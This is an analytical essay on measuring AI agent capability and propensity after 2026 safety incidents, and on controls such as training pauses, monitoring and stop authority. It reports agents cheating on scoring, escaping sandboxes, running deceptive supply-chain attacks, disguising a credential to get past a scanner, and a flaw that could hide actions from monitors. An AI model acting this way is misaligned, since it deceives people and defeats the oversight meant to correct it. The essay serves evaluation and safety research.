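Scores can also rise without any gain in the skill a test is supposed to measure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent tasked with recreating a software package used an unknown weakness in its testing interface to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Someone who saw only the score would have overestimated the agent's programming skill and missed its hacking. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations, so reading only the transcripts of suspicious results isn't enough. Scores can also be wrong by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects Astra's scores on the medical test HealthBench, which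 were wrong because the evaluation had been misconfigured.

A misconfigured task can make ordinary behaviour look like remarkable persistence to someone who sees only that the agent kept going. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abandon a task. The command failed because of a misconfiguration, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

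When evaluators find one misconfiguration, they have to check whether it occurred elsewhere. After agents in misconfigured tests reached real systems, Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$).

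Permission and propensity are harder to tell apart from skill. Bouke writes the chance $e$ that an agent has an effect outside its permitted scope on a given attempt as

$$e = a \times b$$

where $a$ is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and $b$ is the chance that it works. In one study that Bouke cites, agents tried prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and carried them out in 41 per cent, so about half of the runs with an attempt ended in an effect. In another, 23 of 25 runs included an attempt and only 3 succeeded, or 13 per cent of those that tried.

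If only $a$ rises, the agent's propensity has changed. A rise in $b$ could come from weaker barriers or from a more skilful agent that picks better attempts. Bouke acknowledges that the formula doesn't cleanly divide the agent's contribution from the environment's. Evaluators can separate the two by keeping the barriers fixed and changing the agent. They also need a record of blocked attempts, but only 11 of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited scored these separately.

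Propensity can change a great deal while ability stays the same. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a directory that also held the only copy of some passwords. They wrote each job in two versions, identical except that one included a block of text stating what the agent had consent to do. In the paired tests, Claude Code overstepped 17.1 per cent of the time without that block and never with it. Removing the block can't have given the agent any new ability to delete files.

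Qu and colleagues compared the two versions with McNemar's test, which ignores pairs in which both versions gave the same result. If the wording made no difference, each remaining pair should be equally likely to go either way. The reported p-value of 0.00024 matches 13 such pairs all going the same way ($2 \times 0.5^{13}$), and 13 is 17.1 per cent of 76. Because pairing cancels out differences between tasks, a fairly small experiment can detect the effect of a single change.

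The rate of overstepping also depended on the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on which company's coding product it ran in. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which pauses for confirmation before continuing. A team that upgraded its harness and model together could easily mistake the harness's effect for the model's.

Chance is a bigger problem than it seems because evaluators investigate the results that surprise them. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 2 per cent on each of 60 tasks that its evaluators expect it to fail, and they try each task once. The chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.98^{60}$, or 70 per cent. If the agent passes one task, the evaluators will investigate that task, on which it has succeeded in one attempt out of one. Counting that attempt would inflate their estimate of the agent's ability, so they should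 use only fresh runs.

### The reproduction procedure

The first step is to preserve the logs and everything that could have affected the result: the exact model version, the harness code, the complete prompts, the tools and permissions, and the budget. The model's name isn't enough, because developers change models without renaming them. OpenAI notes in Astra's system card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it first launched. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of the research model mainly responsible.

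The team then rebuilds the setting as a closed simulation. It keeps whatever enabled or encouraged the agent's behavior, such as an impossible task or a shared package store, and replaces the outside world with stand-ins. The team can install real software on a network with no outside connection, or have a second language model generate the response to each of the agent's commands. The generated version is quicker to build and can't harm anyone, but a successful attack in it only shows that the second model generated a response in which the attack worked. Real software is therefore better for testing ability, while a generated setting can be good enough for testing what an agent is inclined to do.

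Each rerun should start from a clean copy of the test environment. In AISI's July test, agents found accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on a public website, so a fresh virtual machine for each run would not have isolated the runs from each other. In a closed simulation, the team can also reset the imitation website.

Once the result recurs, the team changes one factor at a time. It might restore the old harness, cut the budget to its previous level, fix the prompt or remove internet access. If the agent still succeeds with the old harness and budget, the changes to them can't explain the overshoot. The team should also run the older model under the new conditions, because those conditions may improve both models by the same amount.

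Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination. Bouke reports figures from a study called *The Missing Boundary* that varied three things: the pressure on the agent to reach its goal, whether the limits on the agent had become unclear, and whether it had a chance to do something unsafe. For the four combinations of the last two, the agents went out of bounds at these rates:

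| | No unsafe opportunity | Unsafe opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Limits intact | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits unclear | 0% | 55% |

Blurring the limits made no difference when the agent had no opportunity, but nearly a sixfold difference when it had one. A team that tested only the first case might have concluded that clarity didn't matter. A team that suspects two causes should test all four combinations.

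Outsiders should then repeat the work with the same model version, since the original team may share an assumption that nobody has thought to question. They also need enough time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see the model's reasoning for only two of them. AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review of the July incident.

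### AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

AISI later built a simulation around the type of attack it had seen in July, a supply-chain attack, in which someone corrupts software that the target relies on. AISI gave agents difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated every tool call, so the agents could not reach any real network or project.

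AISI published its main results on 28 September 2026. TNW reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (its filters against misuse) switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra first made legitimate contributions to simulated open-source projects to build trust, then wrote malicious ones. It also invented identities to deceive the projects' developers.

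OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks earlier, gives a lower figure from AISI's testing. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed. When AISI edited the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. The 12 and 29.2 per cent figures shouldn't be pooled, because a result this sensitive to wording can also shift with small differences in the set-up or in what counts as an attack.

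The edit to the instructions cut the rate 30-fold, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals (9.5 to 15.2 per cent and 0.1 to 1.4 per cent) are far apart. Since the model was equally able in both conditions, the difference must come from propensity. Astra also wasn't simply unaware of the limits. In a subset of runs that AISI chose as more likely to go out of scope, the model considered scope in its reasoning every time. It often tried to ask for permission (81 per cent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent), and in some of those cases it had recognised them as automated.

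The simulation is much weaker evidence about ability. It shows that Astra can plan a long deception and keep it up against a simulated developer, but a real maintainer might have seen through it, as one did in July. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also limited as evidence about ability, because a completed attack requires both an attempt and a success. Astra may have tried more often, or it may have tried equally often and been more convincing. To tell which, one would need to know how many attempts each model made, and then test both with permission to attack.

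### OpenAI's follow-up evaluations

After the July incident, OpenAI also built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises the infrastructure around an ExploitGym task. It found that this rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), neither of which the July agents had.

Changing the harness can't have removed the model's underlying skills, so most of the fall probably reflects propensity. But a new harness can also remove tools that an attack needs. OpenAI could check this by giving the agent an authorised target of equal difficulty in both harnesses. If the agent did equally well in both, missing tools would not explain the fall. OpenAI also says it changed the harness and the system prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

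A reduction of this size takes many runs to establish. If a model attacked in half of its runs at first, a 100-fold reduction would leave a rate of 0.5 per cent. To rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence, evaluators would need 598 consecutive runs without an attack. OpenAI published the ratio but not the number of runs, so outsiders can't judge how precise it is.

A related test in Astra's system card uses a honeypot, a vulnerable target meant to tempt the agent. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second copy of the flag in a service that the agent had no authority to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot 55.4 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reports 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0 for Astra, without stating the effort setting.

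In this test the evaluators had some independent evidence that Astra could reach the second flag. Doing so takes about as much effort as some of the easier ExploitGym problems, and Astra legitimately solved 1.3 per cent of the hard ones. It is therefore unlikely that Astra scored zero because it lacked the ability. OpenAI says it didn't build honeypots into Astra's training to prepare it for this test, though the training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks.

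AISI and OpenAI reached opposite rankings of the same two models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacked the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Apollo Research: falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| AISI: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's results alone suggest that Astra is much less inclined to exceed its instructions, but AISI found an exception in the kind of situation that led to a real incident. Astra's restraint may not extend to open-source projects on the internet, or it may have behaved worse in AISI's test because it treated the test environment as unreal. Neither explanation implies that Astra is less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A propensity score from one setting is also a poor basis for safeguards in another.

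### Sample sizes

AISI's July test had unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. A standard way to express the uncertainty in such a rate is the Wilson interval. For a measured rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. This gives about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent, but only if the runs are independent, which AISI's were not.

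When runs influence one another, each adds less information. If they fall into groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs in the same group, then $n$ runs are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, which are invented figures, 122 runs would be worth about 33, and the interval would widen to between roughly 3 and 22 per cent. The rate also averages over seven models, five of which took no unsanctioned action at all, so it doesn't describe any one of them well.

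Dependence between runs can also exaggerate the difference between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If those ten runs had fallen at random among the 78, a difference at least this unlikely would arise about 2 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. If, say, three of the nine Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds only because the agents found another agent's accounts, the comparison without that effect would be 6 of 43 against 1 of 35, and the probability would rise to about 12 per cent.

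Small samples can also make a new version of a model look better than it is. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April completed the range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 in May, as the technology news site Tech Jack Solutions also reported in *AI Safety News*. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.37, so chance could easily explain the difference. The versions may still differ in ability. If their true success rates were 30 and 60 per cent, evaluators would need about 42 attempts with each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of improvement than the three extra successes.

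Detecting rare behaviour takes far larger samples. OpenAI simulated 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and found serious misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. At those rates, a test of 500 such tasks would produce an average of 0.3 cases from Astra and 0.7 from GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could easily find none from either model.

### Scoring runs in which the agent cheated

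METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

Suppose that evaluators had forecast a horizon of at most 16 hours.

| Estimated horizon | Margin in doublings | Verdict |
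|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | −0.5 | No overshoot |
| 71 hours | 2.1 | Overshoot |
| More than 270 hours | More than 4 | Very large overshoot |

All three rows use the same model and transcripts. The highest estimate is more than 4.5 doublings above the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it used at the time, so the two larger figures are doubtful even apart from the cheating.

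None of these rules measures ability accurately. Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate an agent that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving these runs out probably makes the estimate too high, because agents are likely to cheat most on tasks that are too hard for them, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and the remaining tasks are then easier than the full set. Closing the loophole and running those tasks again is better. If that isn't possible, evaluators can report the range of estimates the rules produce, and they should state beforehand in their forecast which rule will apply.

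An agent that cheats by breaking into the scoring system may still have overshot expectations for its hacking ability, so evaluators should compare the break-in with any forecast they made about hacking.

### Were the 2026 incidents failures of configuration?

A sceptic could accept all the facts about the 2026 incidents and still deny that anyone had misjudged what the agents could do. On this view, laboratories gave capable hacking agents too much access or too few instructions, and the agents used the access they had. Willison was most surprised by AISI's decision to run the agents without restricting their network access, not by the agents themselves.

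Plenty of evidence supports this view. In 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited, the environment let the agent affect things outside its permitted scope, and in 19 an environment meant to be isolated had an open route out. AISI's instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope but, as OpenAI points out, did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed. The instructions given to Anthropic's agents wrongly described the test as a simulation without internet access. In both tests the developers' safeguards were off.

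Bouke's totals can't settle the matter because they show little about how often barriers hold. An attempt that fails quietly is seldom published as an incident. The category of open routes also includes very different cases. AISI deliberately turned on internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out through a package store.

The sceptic is right about some of the incidents. Anthropic's agents were in hacking tests because people already expected them to be good at hacking, and the surprise was that the targets were real. AISI's agents took actions that their access allowed, and the most serious attempt failed. AISI's follow-up of 23 October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, treats the event mainly as a problem of propensity.

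The argument is weakest for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the package store. Nobody gave them that access. Even if including a shared store was a configuration mistake, the sandbox would have been adequate against an agent that couldn't find such flaws. OpenAI relied on it because it underestimated the agents' ability.

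Decisions about permission often depend on such estimates too. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. In the July test, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs with the same access, so access alone didn't produce the behaviour. The comparison shows that a configuration can be tolerable with one agent and unsafe with another, but it doesn't prove a difference in skill, since the five models may have been less inclined to try.

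A direct test could settle much of the disagreement. Evaluators could rebuild OpenAI's package store on a closed network, with its original flaws, and tell an earlier model that it may attack the store. They would give it the same budget and let the agents communicate as they did in July. If the earlier model got out, the incident would be mainly a failure of configuration. If it tried hard and failed where the newer one succeeded, the capability estimate would have been out of date. OpenAI's honeypot test doesn't answer this question because it measures whether a model attacks without permission.

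### Limits of simulation

Results from a simulation can mislead if the agent suspects it is in one. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it had rightly concluded that no real person was involved, the 29.2 per cent rate would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. But models can be wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was in Anthropic's tests. When OpenAI published the system card, AISI was running further experiments to find out how much believing the environment was simulated affected Astra's behaviour.

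Apollo Research had the same difficulty with reassuring results. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. That many runs makes the estimate precise, but it does not make the test more realistic. At a high reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in a short evaluation are not substantial evidence either way for a model that so often suspects a test.

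To measure how realistic its simulation of past coding tasks was, OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to tell the original record of a task from one in which Astra had continued it with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Sol chose wrongly 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Yet Astra voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with a rate of 0.76 per cent in the original records, which came from several models. Among tasks where neither model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious problems than GPT-5.6 Sol. But that comparison excludes only tasks where a model wrote its suspicion down, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor.

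Simulated software has a further limitation when the surprising skill is finding unknown flaws. A language model simulating Hugging Face's servers could not have reproduced the weaknesses that agents discovered there in July, because nobody had described them. It might reject an attack that would work on a real machine, or accept one that would fail. To reproduce that kind of success, evaluators need a copy of the real software, in the version running at the time, on a network the agent cannot leave. They also have to build that network without knowing how well the agent can escape from networks.

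## Stabilising controls while the capability is measured

It can take weeks to reproduce an overshoot and rule out other explanations, and the agent may keep training or working throughout. Stabilising controls are temporary restrictions that keep the risk from growing during that time.

### The case for acting early

The argument for restricting an agent before the measurement is finished has three premises. The developer matched its safeguards to an estimate of the agent's ability that it now knows was too low. Nobody yet knows the true level. Further training or wider access could make an accident more likely or more serious. If all three are true, a developer that waits is relying on its safeguards without knowing how much margin they provide.

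Each premise can fail. The safeguards may have been stronger than necessary, or they may not depend on the skill in question. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, but that was no reason to move the model to a stronger sandbox. The true level may also be partly known. If a well-equipped agent has already failed several hundred attempts at a harder version of the task, evaluators can choose safeguards for the range between the level it has shown and that harder version. The stakes don't always rise with time either. A model that has finished training and is used by a few researchers may be no more dangerous next month unless someone gives it a better harness. The stakes did rise at OpenAI, where unauthorised sharing between agents became more common as training continued.

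Restrictions can also do harm. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred cyber and technology executives signed a letter asking the US administration to lift a ban affecting one of Anthropic's models. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Their companies had a commercial interest in getting the model back, but people who fix software flaws do work more slowly without their best tools.

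A simple inequality brings these considerations together. Let $p$ be the probability that the overshoot is real and the safeguards are inadequate, $L$ the expected harm that a restriction would prevent in that case, and $c$ the cost of the restriction, including any harm it causes. Restricting is worthwhile when

$$pL > c$$

If $L$ is a hundred times $c$, this holds whenever $p$ is above 1 per cent, far below the certainty evaluators want from a reproduction. But the developer bears most of $c$, while others may suffer much of $L$, as Hugging Face did. A company that counts only a tenth of the harm will wait until $p$ reaches 10 per cent.

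### Leaving the validated range

Engineers in safety-critical industries validate a system for a stated range of conditions. If the system leaves that range, it should halt or run in a restricted mode under closer supervision until engineers have validated it for the new conditions. For example, a driverless shuttle approved only for dry roads might stop or slow to walking pace when it starts to snow.

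In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to coding agents that a developer uses internally. One of their methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats an organisation as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. Analysts list the states that could lead to harm and turn each one into a constraint. One such state is a mismatch between the safeguards and what the model can do. The main constraint is that safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times. If they don't, a second constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch, then either upgrade the safeguards or limit the model to what the existing ones can cover.

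Tests give only a lower bound on an agent's ability, so nobody can guarantee that the main constraint holds. This makes the fallback the most important part for overshoot. It is also harder to apply than the shuttle's rule, because a developer has no equivalent of the shuttle's snow sensor. Developers usually learn from a surprising result that the agent is outside the validated range, and by then it may have been there for weeks.

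Carlucci and colleagues describe two ways a mismatch between an agent and its controls can develop unnoticed. When a company upgrades its model, the agent changes immediately, but the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. Controls can also weaken gradually as staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave review rules unchanged while the volume of work grows. Each of these choices may be reasonable, but they all reduce the safety margin. AISI allowed open internet access for earlier models and kept allowing it for stronger ones, which fits this pattern. The analysis covers a generic company reconstructed from public documents, so it identifies hazards to look for and doesn't show that any particular developer has them.

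The principle leaves open whether to halt or to continue under restrictions. An aircraft can't halt in mid-air, but stopping a research agent usually means losing only its unfinished work. In August 2026 OpenAI did both for Astra, pausing internal activities that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements and letting the rest continue.

### Pausing runs and restricting access

Pausing training stops a model's weights from changing, so the model keeps the skills and habits it has learned so far, but it can still run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes separate steps for pausing training and for restricting the use of existing models. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored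 a more limited and secure way of executing code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. The company reported great cost and delay to its research but gave no figures.

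Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the combination of tasks, tools and scoring used to train a model. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or an improved monitor.

A pause also preserves any bad behaviour the model has already learned. Anthropic dealt with that problem in February, when Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of earning rewards without doing its tasks. The company restored a version saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the environments, and lost three days of training as a result.

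Restricting access lets a few evaluators keep studying the model while limiting who else can use it. AISI disabled internal access to its most capable models as soon as it declared an incident in July. Restrictions also hinder people doing legitimate work. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt defensive security work and even long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

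### Narrowing network permissions

AISI announced three changes after its July incident. It is building into its cyber ranges the fine-grained network controls it already used in all its other evaluations, adding monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen, and redesigning its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit. Staff will have to justify internet access each time, and AISI will add checks to confirm that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

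Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt similar practices. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and testers confirm this before each evaluation. They first have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic also wants limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a claim can be false, as it was for the Claude models that broke into real organisations.

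These controls limit what an agent can reach only while the barrier holds, and whether it holds depends on the agent's skill. OpenAI found this again in the autumn, when it had its strongest models attack the offline setting for training and evaluating frontier models that it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the results: agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, escaped their sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated across the barriers between tasks. Redesigning the network on paper would not have revealed these flaws. OpenAI says it repaired them, and that no route it found would have let agents reach the internet easily while hiding from its monitors.

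### Monitoring agents as they work

Monitoring shortens the time between an agent's dangerous action and somebody's response, but it doesn't reduce the agent's ability or reach. OpenAI now requires it whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. On 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to all of that model's other tool use. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions.

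OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed supply of computing power, that would mean about 17 per cent fewer runs ($1 - 1/1.2$).

The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. Responders then have another 30 minutes to clear the most severe alerts, so an agent could continue for about an hour. That would have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face, where agents took nearly 13 hours to gain administrative access, but too slow for a 20-minute attack. Carlucci and colleagues list a late stop command as a hazard in itself, because a delayed signal or a slow organisational procedure can cause one even when everyone makes the right decision.

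Anthropic's new classifier for its internal evaluations removes this wait. If an agent aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm therefore ends a legitimate run. Blocking actions during training is riskier, because a model that loses rewards whenever a monitor intervenes may learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the version it uses in training to avoid creating that incentive.

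Monitors also have flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

### Who may stop and restart work

OpenAI's on-call staff had enough evidence to stop the ExploitGym run on 27 June, but advised that it could continue. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

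Carlucci and colleagues found that companies' published safety frameworks name someone with the authority to expand a model's use before an audit, but no one with the authority to reduce it. Companies may have appointed such people without saying so publicly. A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended defined escalation procedures and regular exercises to test them.

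Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. By the inequality above, a responder who is 95 per cent sure that the alert is false should still pause if a breach would do a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. Without such a rule, the responder has to defend a disruptive interruption that will probably prove unnecessary.

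OpenAI has since centralised the power to stop work in a system called Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before producing output. Once a person or an automated monitor orders a stop, generation ends within 35 seconds. Every job that uses a model as an agent also needs an approved safety case. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it recovers. This rule already applied to frontier research when OpenAI announced the system. This follows the validated-range principle closely, but it means one fault can halt the company's frontier research.

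### The long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI had already stopped and restored internal use of one model before the Hugging Face attack became public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this general-purpose model, which was built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access and saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had not covered.

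One incident happened on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for a public submission on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked external access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and made the submission. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

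OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it. Another company was testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same contest, and that model also built on the method. The leak was harmless, but pausing the model that caused it could not undo it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was not enough, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

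The escape exceeded what the sandbox's designers expected, but it is hard to say how much of the surprise was due to the model's skill. OpenAI emphasises its persistence. An earlier model might have found the same weakness if it had kept looking for an hour, but OpenAI doesn't report testing this.

OpenAI paused internal deployment and turned the failures into new evaluations. It found that its models tended to forget their instructions over long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that followed the whole session and could pause it until the user had reviewed what the agent was doing. Users also got better tools for inspecting long sessions.

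To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The misses included a failed attempt to get into other employees' machines and a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before its 20 July report.

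This is reasonable evidence for cautious reuse, but the replay was an easy test. OpenAI had built the safeguards with failures like these in mind, so the result is little evidence of how they would handle new kinds of failure. The model didn't necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour on each replay, which makes a run without incident hard to interpret. The severity ratings are also too lenient if they depend on outcomes. A command that times out shows the same willingness as one that works, and the next one may not time out.

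The repair also covered only part of OpenAI's work. The company's monitors of written reasoning did not run on the ExploitGym evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on the same day it linked its own agents to the attack.

### Measuring an ability under restrictions

AISI switches off filters and allows internet access to find out the most a model can do. Restrictions might therefore hide some of that ability, lowering the measured score $S$ while the best achievable score $S^*$ stays the same. Pausing the tests is an extreme case, because the testers then learn nothing new about what the models can do. Reuters reported that Anthropic had suspended outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models for "several weeks".

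AISI replies that fine-grained controls can preserve the realism its evaluations need. Its own case partly supports this, because AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and a local copy of those tools would serve much of the same purpose. But OpenAI's agents escaped through its package store, which was a local service of this kind. AISI was still building its controls when it made this argument. The test is whether models score about the same on an authorised task with the controls as without them.

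Some restrictions distort a measurement more than others. If a monitor ends every run at the first attempt to leave the permitted scope, evaluators still learn how often the agent tries, but they need a separate, authorised test to learn how often it would succeed. Explicit instructions to stay in scope have a similar effect. In AISI's simulation, such instructions almost entirely stopped Astra from going out of bounds, although its ability was the same.

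Restrictions therefore belong around the test and on the model's wider use. Inside the test, evaluators can keep the large token budget, the good harness and the disabled filters. Such testing still requires computing power and secure test environments, which other teams may also want. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

### When to lift a restriction

Laboratories lifted most of their 2026 restrictions after carrying out a list of repairs.

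| Restriction | Length | Basis for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, attacks on its own defences, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, in The Tribune: training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Attacks by its own agents, followed by repairs |
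| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks | New practices in place at testing organisations |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | New classifier, with manual review for some |

Completed repairs show that a developer has responded to the problem, but not that the safeguards now match the agent's ability. To show that, evaluators need to measure the agent's ability again, with an upper bound, and test the safeguards against an agent at that upper bound. To rule out an escape rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, they would need to see 299 independent attempts all fail. If an attempt succeeds and engineers repair the flaw, the count has to start again, because the earlier failures were evidence about the sandbox as it was before the repair.

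When attackers do find flaws, evaluators can estimate how many remain by using two teams. If one finds $n_1$ flaws, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If the teams find 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common, they have found 16 of an estimated 20, so about four remain. The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two teams of agents running on the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, which would make $m$ too large and the estimate of remaining flaws too low. A second team therefore tells evaluators more if it uses different people and models.

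The September pause shows how difficult it is for outsiders to check an exit decision. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported that OpenAI paused training after agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites, and would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI later attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In both accounts, OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

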